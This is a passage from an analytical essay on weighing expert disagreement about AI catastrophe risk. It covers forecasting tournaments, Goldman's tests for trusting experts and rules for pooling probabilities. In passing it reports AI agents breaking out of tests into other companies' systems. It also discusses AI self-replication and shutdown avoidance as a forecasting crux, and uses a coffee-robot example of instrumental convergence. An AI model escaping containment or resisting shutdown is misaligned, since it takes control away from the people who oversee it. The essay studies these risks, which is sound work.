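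Other critics suspect the motives behind the warnings. Jordan calls the companies' appeals for a slowdown "theater", and expects their executives to use saving humanity as an excuse when they miss financial targets. He also says that young employees who resign in protest already have their stock options, but Coxon says he left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. LeCun, by contrast, calls the companies' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both critics could be partly right, since a frightening message might put off customers and still help a company with regulators.

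A company's selfish motive is a reason to give its claims less weight, but it doesn't make them false. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that AI executives may have self-serving reasons for wanting a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Some of the best evidence for premise 1 also comes from government testers and cybersecurity agencies, which don't stand to profit from a share sale.

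### What planning these arguments leave standing

Even if all these arguments were sound, some global planning would still make sense. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose bans on open-weight models and licences for powerful ones, which burden companies and ordinary users to stop a few criminals. But they list international cooperation, early-warning systems and compulsory incident reports among policies that would help whatever happens with AI.

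LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Aviation is a good example of what planners want, because nearly every country follows common safety standards set through a UN agency. His view counts against limits on how capable AI may become, but his comparison with jets supports shared engineering rules.

The argument from many steps lowers the probability in premise 1, perhaps by a lot. But with the invented costs used earlier, a plan was worth having at any risk above 0.5%, and the estimate in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* is three times that. The essay gives the example of a doctor who says that donating bone marrow to save a stranger carries a 1.6% chance of death, which would be a reason to think very hard before agreeing. It also recommends spending more to find out whether the true risk is high or low, and governments could share the cost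 of that research.

Some forms of cooperation matter more if countries rely on defenders or warnings. Defenders in one country need to hear about flaws found in another, and a warning is of little use if the company that sees it has no duty to report it. The complaint about distraction is the most direct argument against planning, but it applies mainly to plans focused on extinction, and much less to a plan to protect hospitals from cyberattacks.

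The optimists' case largely leaves out conflict between states. *AI as Normal Technology* deliberately excludes military AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor agree it is a concern. LeCun's doubts about human-level AI don't help an officer decide whether to trust an AI-generated list of targets. The US military was already using AI to help choose targets in Iran in February 2026, which weakens the argument that armies, too, might adopt it slowly.

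## Why experts disagree and which of them deserve more weight

Optimists and pessimists about AI have answered each other's arguments for years, yet their estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are can still differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A government minister with no training in computer science can't settle the technical points, but she can ask why the experts disagree and which of them have earned her trust. More discussion should help if one side hasn't heard the other's arguments, but if they disagree about how the world works, she may have to decide before they agree.

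### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposing views on AI to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the method adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds.

The "skeptical" half of the participants were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The "concerned" half were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, or others in the effective altruism movement had recommended most of this second group.

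The participants' main task was to estimate the chance of an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a near-total collapse of population or the economy that lasts a million years. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

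| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
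| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median estimate began at 250 times the skeptics' and ended at about 170 times. Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had reacted more strongly than expected to the newly released GPT-4. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

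Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Such projects also often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried the method and found that only about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% gave more complicated answers. But the organisers chose the 22 AI forecasters for their strong disagreement, so the results don't show how far ordinary experts would converge.

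### Where the gap comes from

The participants looked for "cruxes", open questions whose answers would change their estimates. A good crux could change someone's estimate a lot, and its answer must not already be close to certain. Most of the questions were due to be settled by 2030.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

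Part of the reason is that a confident skeptic has to expect to remain skeptical. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%.

The larger reason is that the two groups mostly disagree about what happens after 2030. Both expect AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work this century, and over a thousand years their estimates of a very bad outcome are fairly close. But the concerned participants expect the danger mostly before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period. The 405 years between their dates for AI displacing people show how much of the dispute is about speed. (Displacement need not be a disaster, since people might hand over power willingly.)

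The groups also differ on how often AI would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors can't be the main source of disagreement, though, because the groups' estimates of the chance that 60% of humanity would die still differed by a factor of 32.

These disagreements reflect different starting points. The skeptics observe that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrust predictions that depend on a long chain of theory. The concerned participants start from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which draws on an interview with Karger, adds that skeptics tend to think the world is more resilient. Both starting points are reasonable, and it is hard to think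 of an experiment that would show which suits AI better.

The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. They gave their answers in 2023, three years before AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems, so their risk estimates may be higher now. They weren't complacent even then. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

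### Knowing the arguments and believing them

Many AI researchers have spent far less time on these arguments than the 22 forecasters did. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research.

One idea was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of the idea, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard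 the name.

The experts who knew least about AI safety ideas tended to be the least worried. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

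If reading about AI safety makes people more worried, advocates of planning could persuade some optimists with a reading list, which is easier to produce than a treaty. But worry could also lead people to read. People who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that doesn't mean everyone else doubts it because they haven't studied it enough. Joining a safety research group could also make someone both more familiar with the ideas and more worried, because their colleagues are worried.

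The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is also weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers may account for much of this correlation, because they were both the most familiar with safety ideas and by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. They made up about 9% of the sample and mostly came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

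Field ran one test of cause and effect, in which the experts read a short passage, chosen at random from four, and then answered the same questions again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on the answers. This isn't strong evidence against persuasion, because the reading took only five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

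The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had much more exposure to the arguments. They read a long series of essays on AI risk, questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and argued for weeks, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. So familiarity with the arguments doesn't reliably make people concerned, at least when they have already made up their minds. Newcomers may be easier to persuade, as the Harvard audience was.

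Field also found that the more concerned experts knew slightly less about standard machine learning. A minister who discounts engineers' views because they don't know the safety literature should also ask whether safety researchers know how the engineers' systems work.

### Judging experts from outside

Philosophers have studied the minister's problem since Plato, who wondered how someone ignorant of medicine could tell a doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence an outsider can use to choose between experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials and how other experts rate their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

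An outsider usually can't check an expert's technical claims, but she can notice whether the expert answers objections or ignores them. Goldman thinks consistently having an answer is a sign of knowledge, though not proof. He warns against being impressed by quick, polished replies, because people can learn those from a coach.

Academic researchers do best on this test because they publish their reasoning and others can criticize it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, have replied to their critics and publicly admitted mistakes, which gives outsiders something to check. Superforecasters also write down their reasons, and the skeptics could state their opponents' case well.

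AI company staff and security officials have a harder time showing outsiders their evidence, because much of the best of it is secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative about the company's research, and the FBI didn't say how many of the attacks it warned about had occurred. Both may have had good reasons, but outsiders who hear only the conclusion have to rely on other tests.

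Credentials help even less in deciding which experts deserve more weight. LeCun shared the Turing Award with two researchers who are far more worried than he is, so the award can't help an outsider choose between them. A job at OpenAI is evidence of technical skill, and a security clearance gives an official access to secrets but doesn't make her better at interpreting them. Superforecasters are unusual because their main credential is a record of correct predictions, though mostly about events within a year or two.

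### What experts stand to gain

An expert who would profit from being believed deserves less trust, other things being equal. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that difference may be innocent, since companies have reason to study the drugs they think most promising, but funding can distort a body of research even when nobody lies.

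In the debate about AI, every group has reasons to exaggerate the danger and reasons to play it down.

| Group | Reasons to exaggerate | Reasons to play down |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Rules could burden rivals; a dangerous product sounds powerful; colleagues may admire concern | Shares and salaries depend on selling AI; warnings invite lawsuits and regulation |
| Academic researchers | Grants for safety research; public attention | Industry funding; work on AI capabilities; pride in the field |
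| Superforecasters | Paid work from organisations worried about AI | A reputation for staying calm; loyalty to methods that assume slow change |
| Security officials | Larger budgets and powers; blame if they fail to warn | Military AI programmes; fear of causing panic or losing a lead over rivals |

It would be unfair to consider the incentives of only one side. Critics who dismiss a warning from Anthropic because regulation might help the company should be equally wary of reassurance from a company that regulation would hurt. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models have reached a dead end. Safety researchers' jobs depend on people believing that AI is dangerous, while researchers who make models more capable would have to find other work if governments stopped development.

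Ideology can distort judgement as much as money can. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI would find it painful to learn that the danger was small, and would probably lose friends by saying so. A committed believer in technological progress would have much the same difficulty accepting that the danger was large. Outsiders find it especially hard to detect a bias that a whole field shares, because the people best able to point it out also have it.

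Testimony is more useful when it goes against the person's own interests. Jacob Coxon's warning is an example, because he gave up shares by leaving Anthropic. For the same reason, a safety researcher who publishes a lower estimate of the risk deserves extra attention. The adversarial collaboration is a similar case. Open Philanthropy had long funded work on AI risk, yet the study it paid for found that weeks of exposure to the case for concern hardly moved the skeptics.

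Superforecasters probably have the least money at stake, which is an advantage. Their weakness, which everyone else in the table shares, is that nobody can check a forecast about 2100 soon enough to reward or embarrass the person who made it.

### When agreement counts for little

How confident we should be when ten experts agree depends on how they came to agree. It is natural to feel ten times as confident as when one expert says the same thing, but that may not be sensible.

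If an expert is twice as likely to call AI dangerous when it is dangerous as when it isn't, her warning should double the odds that it is. If ten such experts reach the same view separately, the odds go up by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. But if nine of them are only repeating the first, the odds only double.

Goldman shows that the value of a second opinion depends on one ratio:

*(chance that the second expert agrees if the first is right) ÷ (chance that she agrees if the first is wrong)*

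If she would go along with her colleague 80% of the time whether or not the reasoning is right, the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds nothing. If she instead checks the reasoning, and would agree 90% of the time if it were right but only 60% if it were wrong, the ratio is 1.5 and her agreement raises the odds that it is right by half. Her opinion can count even if she doesn't work in complete isolation, as long as she can catch a mistake.

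Experts' views can fail to be independent even if the experts don't copy one another. Any error in METR's study of Anthropic, for example, will affect everyone who relies on it. Colleagues at an AI company see the same internal tests. Allied intelligence agencies share reports, so a joint warning from five countries could rest on one source. Superforecasters who begin with the same historical averages will make the same mistake if AI has no real precedent.

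The adversarial collaboration suggests that each camp listens mainly to its own members. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would cut her estimate from 25% to 6% if three of five named AI safety researchers halved theirs. The same news wouldn't move the median skeptic, but he would go from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

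Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants mostly reasoned that trusted peers would change their minds only in response to surprising new evidence. That is sensible, but if hundreds of people would all follow the same five researchers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent opinions.

Experts can also misjudge how much others agree with them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Readers, in turn, can mistake experts' predictions of one another's opinions for forecasts of what will happen. The average expert on the LEAP panel predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting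 Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and reworded it after a reader objected.

Agreement among experts is most informative when they use different sources and have opposing inclinations. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most restrictions on AI, so when they wrote in September 2026 that the evidence on hacking justified urgent action, they strengthened the case more than another signature from a worried Anthropic employee would have.

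### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence an outsider can get. Most people can't predict a solar eclipse, but anyone can check an astronomer's prediction by looking up on the day. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters gave to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

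| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability on average. That seems like a reason to trust the experts more about AI, but the four questions are closer to one test than to four, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

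The experts were also too hopeful about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median expert had predicted 600,000 and the median superforecaster 320,000. Experts may simply have expected technology to advance quickly, and so been closer to the truth where it did.

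Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting that recent trends would continue, or even that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

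Karger and colleagues noticed that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The worried forecasters may still be consistent, since a person who expects AI to change the world abruptly in 2040 should make ordinary forecasts for 2025. But if distance encourages overconfidence, it can affect skeptics too. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration began with a one-in-a-billion chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and nobody has a forecasting record that could justify such precision.

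Company staff and security officials have no comparable set of scored predictions, only scattered successes and failures. OpenAI's staff knew their models better than anyone, yet took days longer than Hugging Face to work out what those models had done. The Five Eyes' June 2026 warning about AI and hacking looked like a false alarm in September, but not by late November. But before the 2003 Iraq war, American and British intelligence agencies claimed that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors later found none. Together, the two intelligence warnings are reasons to take official warnings seriously and to keep asking for the evidence.

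### A famous proof

A forecast about mathematics shows both the value and the limits of a single striking success as evidence. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one at the time. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. It dates from 1859 and describes how prime numbers are distributed.

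The experts on the panel gave a proof a 60% chance of arriving within 15 years, and it arrived 14 years before the deadline. Their forecast wasn't simply wrong, since they thought a proof more likely than not. But if the chance was the same each year until a proof arrived, their 60% works out to about 6% a year, while a bolder forecast of 95% works out to about 18%. A proof in the first year or so was therefore about three times as likely on the bolder view. A reader who had thought the two views equally credible should now favour the bolder one by about three to one.

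That is a substantial change, but it comes from one event. A forecaster who always expects fast progress will be right about the Riemann hypothesis and wrong about green hydrogen. To tell whether she was right because of insight or temperament, we would need many more results and her other forecasts, including the forgotten ones.

We learn even less about danger from the proof. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked both camps whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. If we gave more weight to whoever was better at predicting mathematical success, we would trust the skeptics, whose median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was 0.12%. Neither camp's estimate of catastrophe depended much on the answer. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 20% if AI solved such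 problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the median skeptic's would be 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

They were right to separate what AI will be able to do from how much harm it will cause. An engineer in 1900 might have predicted how fast cars would go in 1950 without knowing how many people they would kill, because that also depended on brakes, roads, drunk drivers and the law. Predicting harm from AI requires knowing what models can do, who will get hold of them, what those people want, how well defenders will cope and how soon governments will react. Being right about a proof is evidence of skill only at predicting what models can do.

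Waiting won't quickly settle who is right about the rest. Suppose a concerned expert sees a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years until then. She would put the chance of getting through the next 25 years without one at about 93%, and the skeptic would put it at nearly 100%. Twenty-five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only about 7% more likely if he is right than if she is. Those years would be stronger evidence against someone who expects the danger mainly before 2050.

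### Different experts for different questions

The minister therefore shouldn't use one ranking of the four groups for every decision. Company staff are well placed to tell her what an unreleased model can do, because they have seen it and most other people haven't, though government testers with access are a valuable check on them. Security officials are better placed to say whether criminals are already using such models. Academic researchers can tell her whether a test measures what its makers claim, and they can usually criticise a company with less risk to their careers than its employees can.

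Superforecasters have the best general record on questions about the next year or two, such as whether a particular law will pass or an attack will kill more than 50 people. They deserve less deference about AI progress, which they underestimated more than the experts did.

Nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, knows much more about AI models than most superforecasters do, but superforecasters have more practice at turning evidence into probabilities. Neither advantage is large enough to justify using one side's estimate and ignoring the other's.

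## How to combine optimistic and pessimistic estimates

A minister who takes both sides seriously still has to decide how to use an estimate of 0.1% from one expert and 20% from another. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, but disagree.

### When equals disagree

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the standard example. Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. Two of them, who have been equally reliable at this in the past, do the sum in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become roughly as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. (They shouldn't settle on $44, which neither has any reason to believe.)

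This is the equal-weight view, which the philosopher Adam Elga also defends. Suppose you and an equally good judge often disagree about which horse won a race, and each time you are 70% sure that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would think you had been right in about 70 of them. Elga considers it absurd to conclude from this that you are the better judge, when nobody has ever checked a result.

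Thomas Kelly thinks it can be reasonable to keep your view when someone disagrees. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines two people who study the same evidence and give a hypothesis probabilities of 80% and 20%, when the evidence supports 20%. Giving both opinions equal weight would move both people to 50%, as if the evidence no longer mattered. Or suppose the evidence supports 30%, but two careless people say 70% and 90%. If they compare notes and settle on 80%, the equal-weight view seems to make their shared mistake reasonable. Kelly would have people weigh the original evidence as well as each other's opinions, so whoever read the evidence correctly may need to move less.

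This is hard to do in practice because each person usually thinks they are the one who read the evidence correctly. According to a reply to Kelly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mathematician who makes a subtle error in a proof seems reasonable in trusting it when a capable colleague has missed the error too.

The dispute matters less for the minister than for the experts. Kelly accepts that an outsider who knows only the two opinions can reasonably split the difference, and on the technical questions the minister is close to that position. But she should collect all the estimates before combining them, because if she combines them one at a time, the order affects the result. If she starts at 1% and splits the difference first with an expert who says 5% and then with one who says 20%, she ends up at 11.5%, but the opposite order gives 7.75%.

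### Four pooling rules

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

The average is the sum divided by five, or 15.2%. The median is the middle estimate, 5%.

The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 4.0%. The five estimates correspond to odds against a catastrophe of 999 to 1, 99 to 1, 19 to 1, 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Multiplying 999 × 99 × 19 × 4 × 1 gives 7,516,476, and the fifth root of that is about 23.7. Odds of 23.7 to 1 against are a probability of 1/24.7.

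The three rules also react differently when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Original estimates | Lowest estimate becomes one in a million | Highest estimate becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15.2% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 9.6% |

A fourth approach gives some experts more weight than others. In a method the risk analyst Roger Cooke devised, experts first give ranges for quantities in their field whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about as often as they should, and those who do badly may get no weight. If the five experts got weights of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, from the lowest estimate to the highest, the weighted average would be 3.3%. With the weights reversed, it would be 27.1%.

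Dietrich and List (2014) warn in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that probabilities may not add up to 100% if the experts' weights change from topic to topic. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance to an AI accident, 30% to a deliberate attack and 60% to neither, while another says 30%, 10% and 60%. If the minister trusts the first about attacks and the second about accidents, she gets 30%, 30% and 60%, which add up to 120%. To avoid this, she could split the question into steps, relying on engineers for the chance that AI gains a dangerous ability and on security officials for the chance that someone then misuses it, and multiply the two.

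### What each rule assumes

The average makes most sense if one expert has the right picture of the world and we don't know which. If each of the five has a one-in-five chance of being right, the average, 15.2%, is the overall chance of catastrophe.

The weights should change as evidence comes in. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, describes a theorem in which each expert's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to what then happened. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis favoured the bolder forecast by about three to one in this way. If the weights stay fixed, the combined estimate can depend on whether we update the experts' forecasts before or after averaging them.

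The geometric mean of odds doesn't have this problem. Dietrich and List think geometric pooling suits experts who share the same information but interpret it differently. However, raising one expert's estimate from 0.1% to 1% changes the result about as much as raising it from 5% to 35%, since both multiply the odds by roughly ten. The result can therefore depend heavily on distinctions between tiny probabilities, which few people can make reliably.

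If experts have separate evidence, the pooled probability may need to lie outside the range of their estimates. Suppose two experts both started at 1%, and each independently found evidence that raised their estimate to 5%. Combining their evidence gives about 22%. If both had started at 20% and come down to 5%, the same calculation gives about 1%. So the minister needs to ask what the experts thought before they saw their evidence.

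*Aggregating forecasts* describes a rule that tries to correct for this by pushing the geometric mean of odds towards 0% or 100%. The rule raises the odds to a power, which researchers have estimated from their data at between 1.16 and 3.92. For the five experts above, that range gives probabilities from 2.5% down to about one in 250,000. The correction is a poor choice for AI catastrophes because nobody has data on them from which to estimate the power, and the experts have mostly read the same arguments.

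The median doesn't depend on how far each estimate is from the middle. This limits the effect of cranks and typing errors, but it also hides a worried minority. Estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 5% and 5% have the same median as estimates of 5%, 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, although their averages are 3.2% and 39%.

The choice of rule often makes little difference for moderate probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The average is 50%, and the geometric pool, which equals the geometric mean of odds for a yes-or-no question, is 49%. The rules give very different results when some estimates are hundreds of times larger than others, as they are for AI.

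The adversarial collaboration found that skeptics and concerned experts disagree mainly about how the world works. The minister's problem is therefore closer to not knowing which expert has the right picture than to reconciling small differences in how they read the same data. A weighted average is probably her best starting point, but she should also try the other methods to see how much her answer depends on the method.

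### The spread in the tournament

Real forecasts vary as widely as the invented ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the spread of forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
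| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read from the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

If we treat the AI experts' three figures as three people, their average is 5.1% and the geometric mean of their odds is 2.1%. The two methods differ by a factor of about 2.4, while replacing the AI experts with superforecasters changes the median by a factor of eight, so the choice of experts matters more here. But the method of combining estimates can have an effect of similar size, since the average was nearly four times the geometric mean among the five invented experts and about six times in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*.

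Even "equal weight" is ambiguous, because it can apply to groups or to people. The average of the two groups' medians is 1.7% if each group counts equally. But 88 superforecasters and only 29 AI experts answered the question, so the average falls to 1.0% if each person counts equally. Inviting another hundred superforecasters would lower it further, even if they offered no new arguments.

Weighting by performance makes a bigger difference. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the 3% for all AI experts. But that fifth was only five people, and skill at predicting other people's forecasts may have little to do with skill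 at predicting what AI will do. Superforecasters outscored the experts by predicting one another better, possibly because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

### A floor under the average

Suppose a view that puts the risk at *p* gets weight *w*, and all the other views together put it at *q*. The weighted average is

*wp + (1 − w)q*

Since *q* can't be negative, the pooled risk is at least *wp*, no matter how optimistic everyone else is. If *p* is 20%, the pooled risk can be below 0.1% only if *w* is below 0.1/20, or 0.5%.

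An official who wants to call the risk less than one in a thousand must therefore be more than 99.5% sure that the people who say 20% are wrong. The median final estimate among the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration was 20%. Being that sure they are wrong would be hard to justify, because no group has a record of predicting such events.

One objection to averaging is that it lets any extreme view dominate. If someone with no expertise is certain that AI will kill everyone, giving them a weight of 1% makes the pooled risk at least 1%, more than twice the superforecasters' median. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since one of five equally weighted experts can raise the result by 14 percentage points by saying 90% when she believes 20%.

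Some rules avoid this. The preacher has little effect on the median if most people disagree with him. A trimmed average leaves out the highest and lowest estimates, which gives 8.7% for the five experts. The geometric mean of odds has no such floor, because a very low estimate can pull it far down. If one expert says 20% and an equally weighted one says one in a million, it gives 0.05%, while the average is 10%. But a single estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some superforecasters in the tournament answered zero. A single estimate of 100%, like the preacher's, makes it 100%, however little weight he gets. If one person answers zero and another answers 100%, the result is undefined.

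A better answer to the preacher is to give him less weight. His weight should reflect how likely he is to be right, and nobody is entitled to 1% just for having an opinion. If he gets one part in 100,000, he adds at most 0.001% to the risk. The minister can then argue about whether worried AI researchers deserve more than 0.5%, which depends on their evidence and reasoning.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

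Narayanan and Kapoor think no pooling rule can make these estimates credible. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. One is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but there are no cases like extinction from AI. Another is to calculate it from a theory, which works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is to point to a record of good forecasts, but they argue that such a record can't show skill at predicting very rare events.

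They support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. We would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of F outscoring G under one common scoring rule, and roughly a trillion under another.

That is a good reason not to infer much from forecasters' overall scores, but a more direct test would reveal G's overestimates sooner. Of 5,000 events to which G gave 1%, about 50 should happen if G is right, but only about 25 would on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. This test is feasible for burst pipes or plane crashes but not for AI catastrophes, so their conclusion still holds for the case they care about.

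They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Combining estimates doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. Scoring rules can also push estimates up. One common rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. But that penalty applies only after the event, and nobody would be left to apply it after human extinction. Even with dangers that people would survive, a forecaster who said one in a million when the true chance was one in a thousand would need to forecast about 700 of them to have an even chance of seeing one happen.

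Narayanan and Kapoor think the unreliability of these estimates matters because governments owe the public an explanation when they limit people's freedom. A ban on releasing open-weight models would place a real burden on people who could reasonably reject a risk estimate that nobody can justify.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, but its vagueness makes it harder to hold someone to. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting site with an interest in the matter, but the point is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would raise it.

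Hickman also argues that numbers show how people would change their minds. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The skeptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand implies an estimate of at least one in 100,000 today. Hickman doesn't notice this, but it helps her case, because nobody could have spotted the mistake if the skeptic had said only that the risk was "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

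Her best example of a useful forecast is less relevant. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still saying it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on February 24. This shows a crowd can forecast a war a few weeks ahead, when satellites can photograph the troops. Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute this, and they support forecasting AI's progress on well-defined milestones.

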